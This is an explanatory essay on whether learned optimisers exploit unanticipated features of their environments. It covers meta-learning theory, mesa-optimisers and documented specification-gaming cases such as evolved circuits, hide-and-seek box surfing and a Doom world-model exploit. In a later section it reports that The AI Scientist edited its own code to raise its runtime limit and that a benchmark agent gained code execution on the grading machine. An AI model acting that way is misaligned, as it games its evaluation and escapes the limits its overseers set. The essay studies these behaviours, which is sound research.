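# Can Learned Optimisers Exploit Features of Their Environment That Designers Did Not Anticipate?

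## What is a learned optimiser, and what counts as exploiting an unanticipated feature?

A learned optimiser is a computer system that an automatic search produces and that itself learns, plans or searches when it runs. Engineers write the search, choose what it can vary and how to score the results, and keep what scores best, rather than designing the system's way of learning by hand. The search may use simulated evolution, which mutates candidates and breeds from the good ones, or gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to improve the score. More recently, some searches use a language model to propose changes to a program.

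A solution found by such a search sometimes scores well by relying on something the designers did not know about or did not think mattered, such as a bug in a simulator or a weakness in the grading code. Researchers have long shared these cases as anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathered 32 surprising results from work on simulated evolution, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 from across machine learning. Both collections include cases because someone found them surprising, so neither can be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

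### Two levels of learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task, and the agent's score is its total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Ordinarily, a human designs the algorithm that uses experience to improve the policy.

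Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out what changes when a machine designs it instead. They treat a learning algorithm as a function $f$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered so far and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy:

$$\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for whatever is adjustable about the algorithm itself. Running $f$ on one task is the inner loop. Around it runs an outer loop, which adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

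$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + \cdots + G_H\,\right]$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward from the $i$-th episode of a trial in which $f_\theta$ does the learning. A trial has $H$ episodes, and the sum leaves out the first $K$, which are practice and don't count. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness within a trial and over tasks, which are drawn from a distribution that the designers supply. This arrangement is called meta-learning. In the survey's toy example, an agent has to reach a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. After the outer loop trains it on many such goals, it finds a new one within a handful of episodes, where a standard algorithm starting from scratch might need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

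The designers' wishes enter that formula only through the tasks and their rewards. In practice, as Beck and colleagues point out, meta-learning moves much of the human effort from designing the algorithm to building the training environments. Any mistake in those environments is then a mistake in the only description of the job available to the search.

"Outer search" is a useful general name for the upper level because that level need not involve reinforcement learning. The lower level, the learner, takes several forms.

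- A learned update rule is a trained formula or small network that adjusts another network's weights, in place of a hand-written rule such as the widely used Adam. (Machine-learning papers often keep the phrase "learned optimizer" for this kind alone.) Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained one in 4.5 hours of GPU time on four small image-classification tasks. It then trained a language model of 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger than any in its own training.
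- An agent can learn to learn within its episodes. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, by slow, ordinary reinforcement learning. They let that state persist across several episodes of the same task. The state then did the fast learning on tasks the network had not met. Nobody programmed it to explore: as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward counts over all the episodes together, so finding out early what the task is pays off later.
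- Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind, on their project page *disco rl*, describe a reinforcement learning rule that a search discovered. A neural network defines how agents update themselves, a large population of agents uses it in many environments, and the outer loop adjusts the network according to how well they do. The finished rule trains new agents in environments that played no part in its discovery.
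- A language model can adapt to its context, the text in front of it, while its weights stay fixed. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their own earlier answers with a numerical reward for each, and later answers improved.
- Some agents rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that calls it, gives it tools, and runs and checks its work. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe an inner loop in which the agent works on tasks and an outer loop that diagnoses failures, proposes code changes, tests them and keeps the ones that pass. There are variants without a separate outer loop. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems that *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists, starts with only a command line and writes new tools in the middle of a task.

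Researchers dispute whether a language model in this position learns from its score. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) repeated the simplest version of the set-up with six models on four benchmarks, and found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards hardly changed the improvement curve. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts also worked as well as real ones. These results are consistent with Song and colleagues' observation that answers improve, but interpreting that improvement as reinforcement learning looks doubtful, at least for this bare form of feedback.

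*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a stricter term than "learned optimiser". It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system's behaviour is not enough to make it an optimiser under this definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, because its designer did that. When a training process (the "base optimiser") produces a model that is an optimiser in this sense, the paper calls the model a "mesa-optimiser" and the objective it searches with its "mesa-objective". Programmers do not write the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the training objective, and the paper bases a safety argument about goals on this possible difference.

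Learned optimisers in the looser sense include recurrent networks that adapt to new tasks, whether or not anyone has found a search process inside them. They also include learned update rules, which Hubinger and colleagues set aside as "meta-optimisation" because the rules' designers gave them the task of optimising. A system can rely on a simulator bug without having a mesa-objective.

### The environment as built

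When designers set up a search, they have an environment in mind, such as a racing game with a track, some rivals and a finishing line. The actual environment is everything that can affect the score, including the simulator and its bugs, the hardware and the room it stands in, the scoring code, and any human judges. An unanticipated feature is a property of the actual environment that the designers did not know about or did not expect to matter. A system exploits an unanticipated feature when it raises its score by relying on that feature.

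Only the environment as built influences the search. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy optimises the implemented reward, whatever the designer imagined. Dharna and colleagues extend the point to rules and physics. Human players respect many unwritten constraints out of common sense or familiarity with the game, while an agent is bound only by what the code enforces. People can be part of the built environment too. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a human watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object, and the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object.

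### Flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by a flawed environment. The boat-racing agent exploited a flawed reward when it circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. Agents that played hide-and-seek had a reward that matched the game, but they learned to surf on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The 2018 collection made nearly the same distinction, between "misspecified fitness functions" (fitness is the term for score in evolutionary computation) and "unintended debugging".

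A pair of definitions in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how closely the two resemble each other. Write $J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ under reward function $\mathcal{R}$. Two reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{R}'$ are hackable, on a definition that goes back to Joar Skalse and colleagues in 2022, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

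$$J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{R}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{R}'}(\pi)$$

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the boat game, if $\mathcal{R}$ is points and $\mathcal{R}'$ is winning the race, circling ranks above finishing under $\mathcal{R}$ but below it under $\mathcal{R}'$. Model exploitation is defined the same way, except that the reward is fixed and the comparison is between two transition models, $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$, which give the probability of each outcome of an action. The definition applies to any two such models, so one can be the simulator in which boxes carry riders and the other the physics its designers had in mind. Both definitions require only that a pair of policies with reversed rankings exist, not that a search will find it.

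In practice, the boundary between a flaw in the environment and a flaw in the reward is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their cases, researchers rewarded a team of agents for winning small battles in the combat game StarCraft II, and the rewards rose. The agents had learned to run out of the zone in which they controlled their units, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well. The researchers changed the boundary of the zone so that the built-in AI could not take over, which makes this a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues point out that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover instead. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever across an endless plain. The designers fixed this by adding both walls and a penalty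 for leaving.

In the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) go further and treat simulator bugs as a kind of misspecified task. Their example is a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is the designers' wrong assumptions about the physics, rather than the bug itself, and that assumptions about real traffic or real customers can be wrong in the same way. That seems right. Separating simulator bugs from other misspecified tasks still helps in deciding what to repair, but the label often depends on which repair somebody chose.

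### Neither intention nor harm

Exploiting a feature, as used here, implies no intention and need not be harmful. The process that finds loopholes also finds useful results. Mario Krenn, a physicist, wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum-optics experiments from a fixed set of parts. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed the combined state could have at most $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions. The program reached ten by arranging the light paths so that which crystal the photons came from became another property to entangle, a possibility Krenn had not considered. His account in Dharna and colleagues' collection also describes a new line of research that grew out of the result.

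The same behaviour can be both a discovery and a hazard. Another of their cases concerns a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished physicists who had spent years on their own controllers. It did so partly by using coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

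### Fixed designs, and learners that find features themselves

It matters a great deal which of the two levels comes upon the feature.

In case A, the outer search finds the feature. It tries many candidates, some of which happen to depend on the feature, and keeps those because the dependence raises their score. The result is a fixed design with the dependence built in, which finds no new features once the search has stopped. Examples are the tokamak controller and the evolved circuit that scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, when its designers wanted it to generate its own signal.

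In case B, the outer search produces a learner, which discovers the feature while it runs. The feature may never have arisen during the search, because the search selected for a general ability to find out what raises the score. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the mechanism for recurrent networks. The inner algorithm runs in the network's activations, can keep learning after the weights are frozen, and can have very different properties from the outer algorithm that trained the network.

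Suppose an RL²-style agent has trained on thousands of simulated mazes and is then placed, with its weights frozen, in a maze where a wall has a gap by mistake. If it happens to go through the gap and gets the reward sooner, it may well go straight there in the next episode, although no training maze had a gap. Whether it does depends on how well its learned exploration generalises beyond the training mazes, and Beck and colleagues list generalisation to broader ranges of tasks among the field's open problems.

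Recorded examples of case B mostly involve language models. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run. When one experiment hit the limit, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to repair faults, describes a more serious case in which an agent used a flaw in the environment of an earlier version of a task to gain the ability to run code on the grading machine.

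Neither is as clear-cut as the maze. A model trained on vast amounts of code has presumably seen many time limits, so perhaps only this one was new to it. The AI Scientist also did not need to learn from reward, which Kwon and colleagues' results suggest language models do poorly, because it could read the limit in the script.

Agents that edit their own harness mix the two cases. During a run, the agent may stumble on a trick that satisfies the grader, which is case B. If the agent then writes the trick into the harness code and the score rises, the outer loop keeps the change, and the trick becomes part of every later run.

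## What have automatic searches found that their designers overlooked?

Most well-documented exploits are instances of case A, in which the outer search finds the feature and builds it into a fixed design. The most careful records come from evolved electronics, because an engineer can warm a circuit, move it elsewhere on the chip or disable parts of it, and measure what changes.

### A tone detector that depended on unconnected cells

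Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used simulated evolution to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of many small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits stored in its memory. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of these cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted the output to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

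The task was difficult because a signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat far more slowly, one every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. An engineer would normally add a clock, or a resistor and capacitor to act as a timer. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible.

He started from 50 random configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst $t$ to give a reading $i_t$. With $S_1$ as the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ as the set of 10 kHz bursts, the score was

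$$F \propto \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed as much as possible between the tones. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are almost equal, and differ only because of a flaw in the measuring equipment: the integrator responded very slightly differently to the two frequencies. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this flaw gave a small positive score to circuits that simply passed their input through to their output, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

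The search then progressed steadily. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was more or less copying its input. Thompson wrote that the waveforms he saw on his oscilloscope in the middle of the run would have looked absurd to a digital designer, because the logic gates were not doing logic. Each gate is a small group of transistors that designers normally keep either fully on or fully off, but nothing in the search enforced that convention. From about generation 4,100 he could see no errors. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

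To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first excluded those with no path of wires to the output, about half the total. A program then fixed cells at constant values one by one and kept each change that did no harm. He counted 32 cells that contributed to the circuit's behaviour. But the circuit also got worse when he fixed certain cells with no connected path to the output. One had two active connections routed through it, and fixing its own output, which was not connected to anything, severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

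The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. The chip's temperature had varied over about 10 °C while the population evolved, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. He also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% worse there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

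He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to find out how the circuit kept time and only partly succeeded. The circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same type. Whenever the input went high, every loop in the circuit settled within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed still until the input fell again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output correctly reflected whether the pulse had been long or short. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. They could better explain the unconnected cells, which lay beside the signal paths whose delays mattered most. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

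Thompson had deliberately removed the usual engineering constraints so that the search could use whatever the silicon happened to do, but he had not foreseen the particular form this would take. He worried that circuits found this way would fit the conditions of their evolution too closely, and he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

### A radio that scored as an oscillator

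Layzell ran into a clearer case of a search satisfying a score in the wrong way. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own, at 25 kHz. The search could wire up ten transistors in almost any combination through a board of programmable switches. Layzell left out capacitors, the usual source of timing, because large ones are hard to build into a chip. The score was

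$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\Big(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output and $f$ its frequency, each averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so each test covered 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The ratio rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. The constant $k$ sets how much frequency counts relative to strength. If the frequency was 60 Hz or lower, the circuit's score was just $a$.

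The term $a$ rewards any output, even noise. Layzell added it because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so his earlier attempts, which rewarded only genuine oscillation, gave the search nothing to improve. He added the 60 Hz cut-off because the equipment might otherwise have counted the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity as an oscillation. So Layzell had thought about stray signals in the room and blocked the one he expected.

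Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby laboratory computers. These waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance. If someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

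The successful oscillators also depended on odd details of their hardware and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%. In an earlier experiment, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch them, because it had been their path to ground. He confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Other oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when he reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. This suggests that they needed some leftover charge to start.

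A longer test would presumably have exposed the radios, since a look at the oscilloscope was enough to reveal them. But Bird and Layzell were more interested in them as a discovery than as a fault. They argued that the search had built a new kind of sensor, and that the only earlier device to do so was an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They also argued that a search run in simulation could never build one, because whoever writes the simulation must decide in advance which parts of the world can affect the circuit and how.

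### Hide-and-seek and other simulated worlds

Their argument holds for radios, since nobody writing a circuit simulator would think to include the computer across the room. But a simulator can contain interactions that its programmers added without realising it. The hide-and-seek game is the best-documented example, because its designers recorded when each strategy appeared.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move. At every step after that, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents got no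 reward for touching the objects. The designers had already dealt with the hiders' early trick of running away forever behind a wall, partly by adding a penalty of −10 for leaving an 18-metre square.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by moving boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag ramps to the forts and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area first and lock them there. The designers expected the contest to end at this point.

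After 380 million games in total, the seekers had found a way to reach the fort despite the locked ramps. They brought a box to one of the ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. The movement command worked even when an agent wasn't standing on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move itself and the box together.

The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort, which partly closed the loophole without any change to the code. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, and the hiders' average reward kept falling. The hiders also found an exploit. According to a passage from OpenAI's blog post that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, hiders could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI acknowledged in the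 post that the designers had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

The experiments also give some idea of when a search will find such a flaw. The team trained agents in seven versions of the game, with different amounts of variation between games. All six strategies, including surfing, appeared in the three versions with randomly placed walls and rooms. In the four without walls, progress stopped at the second or fourth strategy, so no agents surfed, though the flaw in the movement command was presumably there in all seven. Finding the flaw also depended on training time. The standard set-up needed about 132 million games to reach the locked-ramp stage, and if the designers had stopped there, they would have had no sign that surfing was possible.

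A variant of the game shows how a strategy can survive changes to the rules. The team scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of the space and scored the game only on food. Seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they took, and hiders lost 3. The designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This was within the rules and didn't involve a physics bug.

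In the standard version of that game, hiders lost a point for being too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed this penalty, the strategy emerged about twice as quickly, with one hider staying inside the trap alongside the seekers. When they applied the penalty for the whole game, the strategy took about twice as long to appear, and the hiders instead stayed in the middle and pushed the seekers towards the corner with a long box. The hiders found the strategy in all three versions of the game.

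The StarCraft agents that let the game's built-in AI fight for them were also trained under a sound reward scheme. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in the first experiments, which did not use reward shaping (extra points for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy). The team took the rising rewards as a sign that the agents were learning to fight, and found out otherwise only by watching them play. With reward shaping, agents in the same set of battles found another way to score from the points for damage. Some enemy units have shields that recharge, so the agents left those units alive, waited for the shields to recover and hit them again.

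A rule can also hide a possibility that the designers had dismissed. Researchers working with a simulated humanoid wanted to collect as many ways of walking as they could, classified by the share of time that each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a share near zero was impossible. The standard version of the task ends a trial as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height. When the team removed this rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself forward on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor. In an earlier evolutionary search, a six-legged robot similarly flipped onto its back to move without using its feet. The two searches used different algorithms, so the behaviour is not specific to one method.

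### A controller trained inside a learned model of Doom

Human programmers wrote the physics in all of those simulators. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used neural networks as the simulator instead. One network learned to compress each frame of a video game into a short code, and a second learned to predict the next code from what had happened so far. Together they could generate an imitation of the game. An evolutionary method then trained a very small controller, which in one experiment practised only in the imitation. That experiment used Take Cover, a Doom scenario in which monsters throw fireballs that the player has to avoid.

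In the first experiments, the controller scored well in the imitation of the game because its movements had effects that are impossible in the real game. In some runs, they kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons, in a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote. First, the controller could access the prediction network's internal state, which they compared to letting a player look at the game engine's memory, so it could search for movements that steered that state directly. The second, more general reason is that the prediction network was accurate only in situations like those it had learned from, and a search for high scores tends to move towards unfamiliar situations where the network's errors happen to raise the score. A policy found this way scores well in the model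 but fails in the game. This fits the earlier definition of model exploitation, since the learned model and the real game are two transition models that rank the same policies differently.

Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. The second network outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Raising it makes the imitation noisier, so tricks that depend on the network reacting in exactly one way become unreliable. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a second account of the same work, reports that a higher temperature helped keep the controller from taking advantage of the model's imperfections. Controllers that did well at high temperature also generally did better in the normal setting. The final controller, trained in the imitation,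 solved the real Take Cover.

This is stronger evidence than most of the other cases provide, because the controller could be scored in both the imitation and Doom itself. The gap between the two scores measured how much of the controller's score in the imitation came from the model's errors. In the hide-and-seek case, someone had to watch a box slide across the floor and judge that the designers had not intended it.

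### Coils on a working tokamak

The tokamak controller worked on the real machine, so its designers could not have found the problem by comparing two environments. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, told the story in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The reactor belonged to the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose physicists had doubted that a neural network could match their controllers.

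The physicists knew that a controller would strain the machine if it steadied the plasma with coils installed for another purpose, and they feared that this might eventually break it. They would never have designed such a controller themselves, so it had apparently not occurred to anyone to forbid one. This knowledge was so familiar that they overlooked the need to write it down, and the score did not measure strain.

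The team took the coils away from the controller and retrained it. They could instead have kept the coils available and added a penalty for strain. Removing the coils is safer when the designers can identify the dangerous part, because a penalty would have to be large enough and would need a good measure of strain. However, Riedmiller's account is a recollection, and it gives no figure for the size of the strain or how close the machine came to damage.

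### How much the cases can support

Automatic searches find and use features that their designers overlooked. Thompson and Layzell took their circuits apart and measured them, surfing appeared in several versions of hide-and-seek, and the Doom controller's trick depended on errors that were absent from the real game. The searches included genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning, and the features they used included stray capacitance, a movement command, a neural network's mistakes and a set of real coils. It seems unlikely that a peculiarity of one method explains all of these results.

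Most of these systems did not learn after the search had selected them. Thompson's circuit, for example, scored lower when he moved it to another part of the chip, and it could not adapt. The outer search restored its performance by running for another 100 generations. The tokamak controller likewise needed retraining after it lost its coils.

The hide-and-seek agents come closest to being an exception. They had a memory that lasted through a game, and they could cope with slightly more boxes and ramps than they had met in training. But the seekers learned surfing through changes to their weights over hundreds of millions of games, not within a single game. When Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks using the same objects, the agents beat both comparison groups on only three. The team thought the agents' skills were tangled together and hard to reuse. These cases are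 therefore good evidence about what an outer search will select, but weak evidence about what a learner will discover for itself after the search ends.

Collections of surprising cases can't show how often such surprises happen. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", and elsewhere that mischief is the rule for AI agents. Their collection includes 16 new accounts from the scientists involved. Their conclusion may be true, but they could have collected the same cases if such behaviour were rare. Even for Layzell's experiment, where the number of runs is known, there is a figure only for how many succeeded as oscillators, not for how many of the other ten became radios.

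These anecdotes could make exploits look either more or less common than they are. Searches that find ordinary solutions don't become anecdotes, which makes exploits look more common. But an exploit becomes an anecdote only if someone notices it, and nobody noticed these from a high score. Layzell looked at an oscilloscope, the StarCraft team watched the agents play, and the physicists in Lausanne recognised a use of their own coils that they would have ruled out. If a circuit had picked up a cleaner radio signal that looked like a proper 25 kHz oscillation on the screen, Layzell might well have counted it as a success.

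## Why does a search over learners favour those that use such features?

A search that selects learners instead of fixed designs can favour those that check whether a feature works and use it if it does. This follows from the objective that such searches maximise and doesn't require an unusual search or learner.

### The two-level objective

Let $m$ be a training environment as built, bugs included, and let $p_{\text{built}}(m)$ be how often it comes up in training. The outer search looks for the settings $\theta$ of the learning algorithm $f_\theta$ that earn the most on average:

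$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_m p_{\text{built}}(m)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid f_\theta, m\,\right]$$

Here $G$ is the total reward that counts towards the score when $f_\theta$ learns in $m$. This is the same meta-learning objective as before, with the average over environments written out. The formula has no term for the environments the designers had in mind.

Now suppose that some feature works in a fraction $q$ of the training environments. A learner that uses it gains $g$ points in those environments and loses $c$ points in the others, where the feature misleads it or wastes its time. On average it beats an otherwise identical learner that ignores the feature whenever

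$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c$$

A learner can shrink $c$ by testing the feature once before relying on it. If the learner loses almost nothing by testing, the test is worthwhile even when the bug is rare. The inequality holds for any learner, including learned update rules, and it suggests that an outer loop can reward the use of a feature even when the inner algorithm has no incentive to use it.

### Training frequencies as prior beliefs

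Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what the ideal solution to such an objective looks like. Their simplest case is prediction. The training program picks a hidden source $m$ with probability $P(m)$, for example a coin with a certain bias, and shows the learner a sequence of its outputs. Before each output the learner has to assign probabilities to what will come next, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to what actually happened. It never finds out which source it has. The lowest possible average penalty goes to the learner that predicts

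$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_m P(m \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid m, x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the next output and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. In words, the best learner works out how probable each source is, given the sequence so far, and averages the sources' predictions using those probabilities as weights. This is Bayesian inference. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with before it has any evidence, is simply how often each source came up in training.

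A learner can make Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Many different coins produce the training sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, and heads-heavy coins are over-represented among them in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A learner that merely matches how often heads comes next in those sequences therefore gives the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal predictor has to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, and after $t$ tosses with $n_H$ heads it gives heads a probability of $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$. When they plotted the network's internal states, they found a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

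The same reasoning applies when the learner acts for rewards. The ideal learner chooses whatever has the highest expected total reward under its updated probabilities, so it will give up some reward now to find out which environment it is in if it expects the information to bring more reward later. If a bug lets one particular move skip the hard part in 5% of the training environments, the ideal learner enters each new environment with a 5% probability that the move works there, and it tries the move if doing so loses little reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) cautions that such an agent acts as if it held beliefs about the hidden task but doesn't need to compute them internally.

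Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the theory on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten were prediction tasks. The other four were bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly between arms, like the levers of slot machines, whose payouts it doesn't know at first. For each task they trained ten recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps. In the prediction tasks they gave the networks and the ideal agent the same observations and compared their predictions at every step. In the bandit tasks they compared rewards instead, because several strategies can be equally good. On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent. Networks from different training runs behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

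They also compared the agents' internal states by training a separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's. The ideal agent's states were enough to reproduce the trained network's outputs. The reverse didn't always work, probably because the networks kept distinctions that the ideal agent drops, such as the order in which heads and tails came up. This evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks matched the ideal agent's states fairly well.

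Similar results exist for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained across many tasks tracked the Bayesian average almost exactly and could identify the type of task from three or four examples.

Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known solutions, and they say their conclusion holds when the network can represent the ideal policy and training finds it. Either condition may fail in a more complex task. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the optimum "very strong". A trained network's prior may therefore differ from its training frequencies, and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) proposes a method for measuring which prior a transformer has absorbed. None of the 14 tasks contained a bug, so the experiments support only the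 claim that training frequencies become something like a prior. The argument for extending that claim to bugs is that the objective treats them like everything else in the environment.

Designers may also run a search over learners without meaning to. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, will keep returning to the same internal state even though the source of the data has changed. Each return works like the start of a new task, so ordinary training becomes meta-learning. The downside, they write, is that "we cannot easily control what will be meta-learned".

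### Why a learner needs some regularity

In a simple game, a learner has ten pulls on a machine with ten arms. One arm, picked at random before the game starts, gives 1 point on every pull, and the other nine always give 0. The sensible strategy is to try the arms one by one until one gives a point, then stay with it. If the learner finds that arm on pull $k$, it earns $11-k$ points. Every $k$ from 1 to 10 is equally likely, so the average is $(10+9+\cdots+1)/10 = 5.5$.

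This strategy relies on the winner staying the same from one pull to the next. If the game moved the winner at random before every pull, the result of one pull would not help with the next, and every strategy would average 1 point. So even a learner that explores honestly beats chance only by relying on a regularity in its environment.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the "no free lunch" theorem for classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. Averaged over all possible probability distributions, no classifier does better than random guessing on the test set. For every situation in which a classifier does well, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes from such results that any method that learns purely from data must have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency that determines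 where it succeeds and where it fails.

How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the average over all possible problems has little practical relevance, because the problems people care about share a lot of structure and neural networks suit them well. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems rule out general-purpose learning, but it doesn't help a designer who is worried about bugs. An outer search faces only the training environments, and it adjusts the learner's biases to whatever structure they share, which can include bugs.

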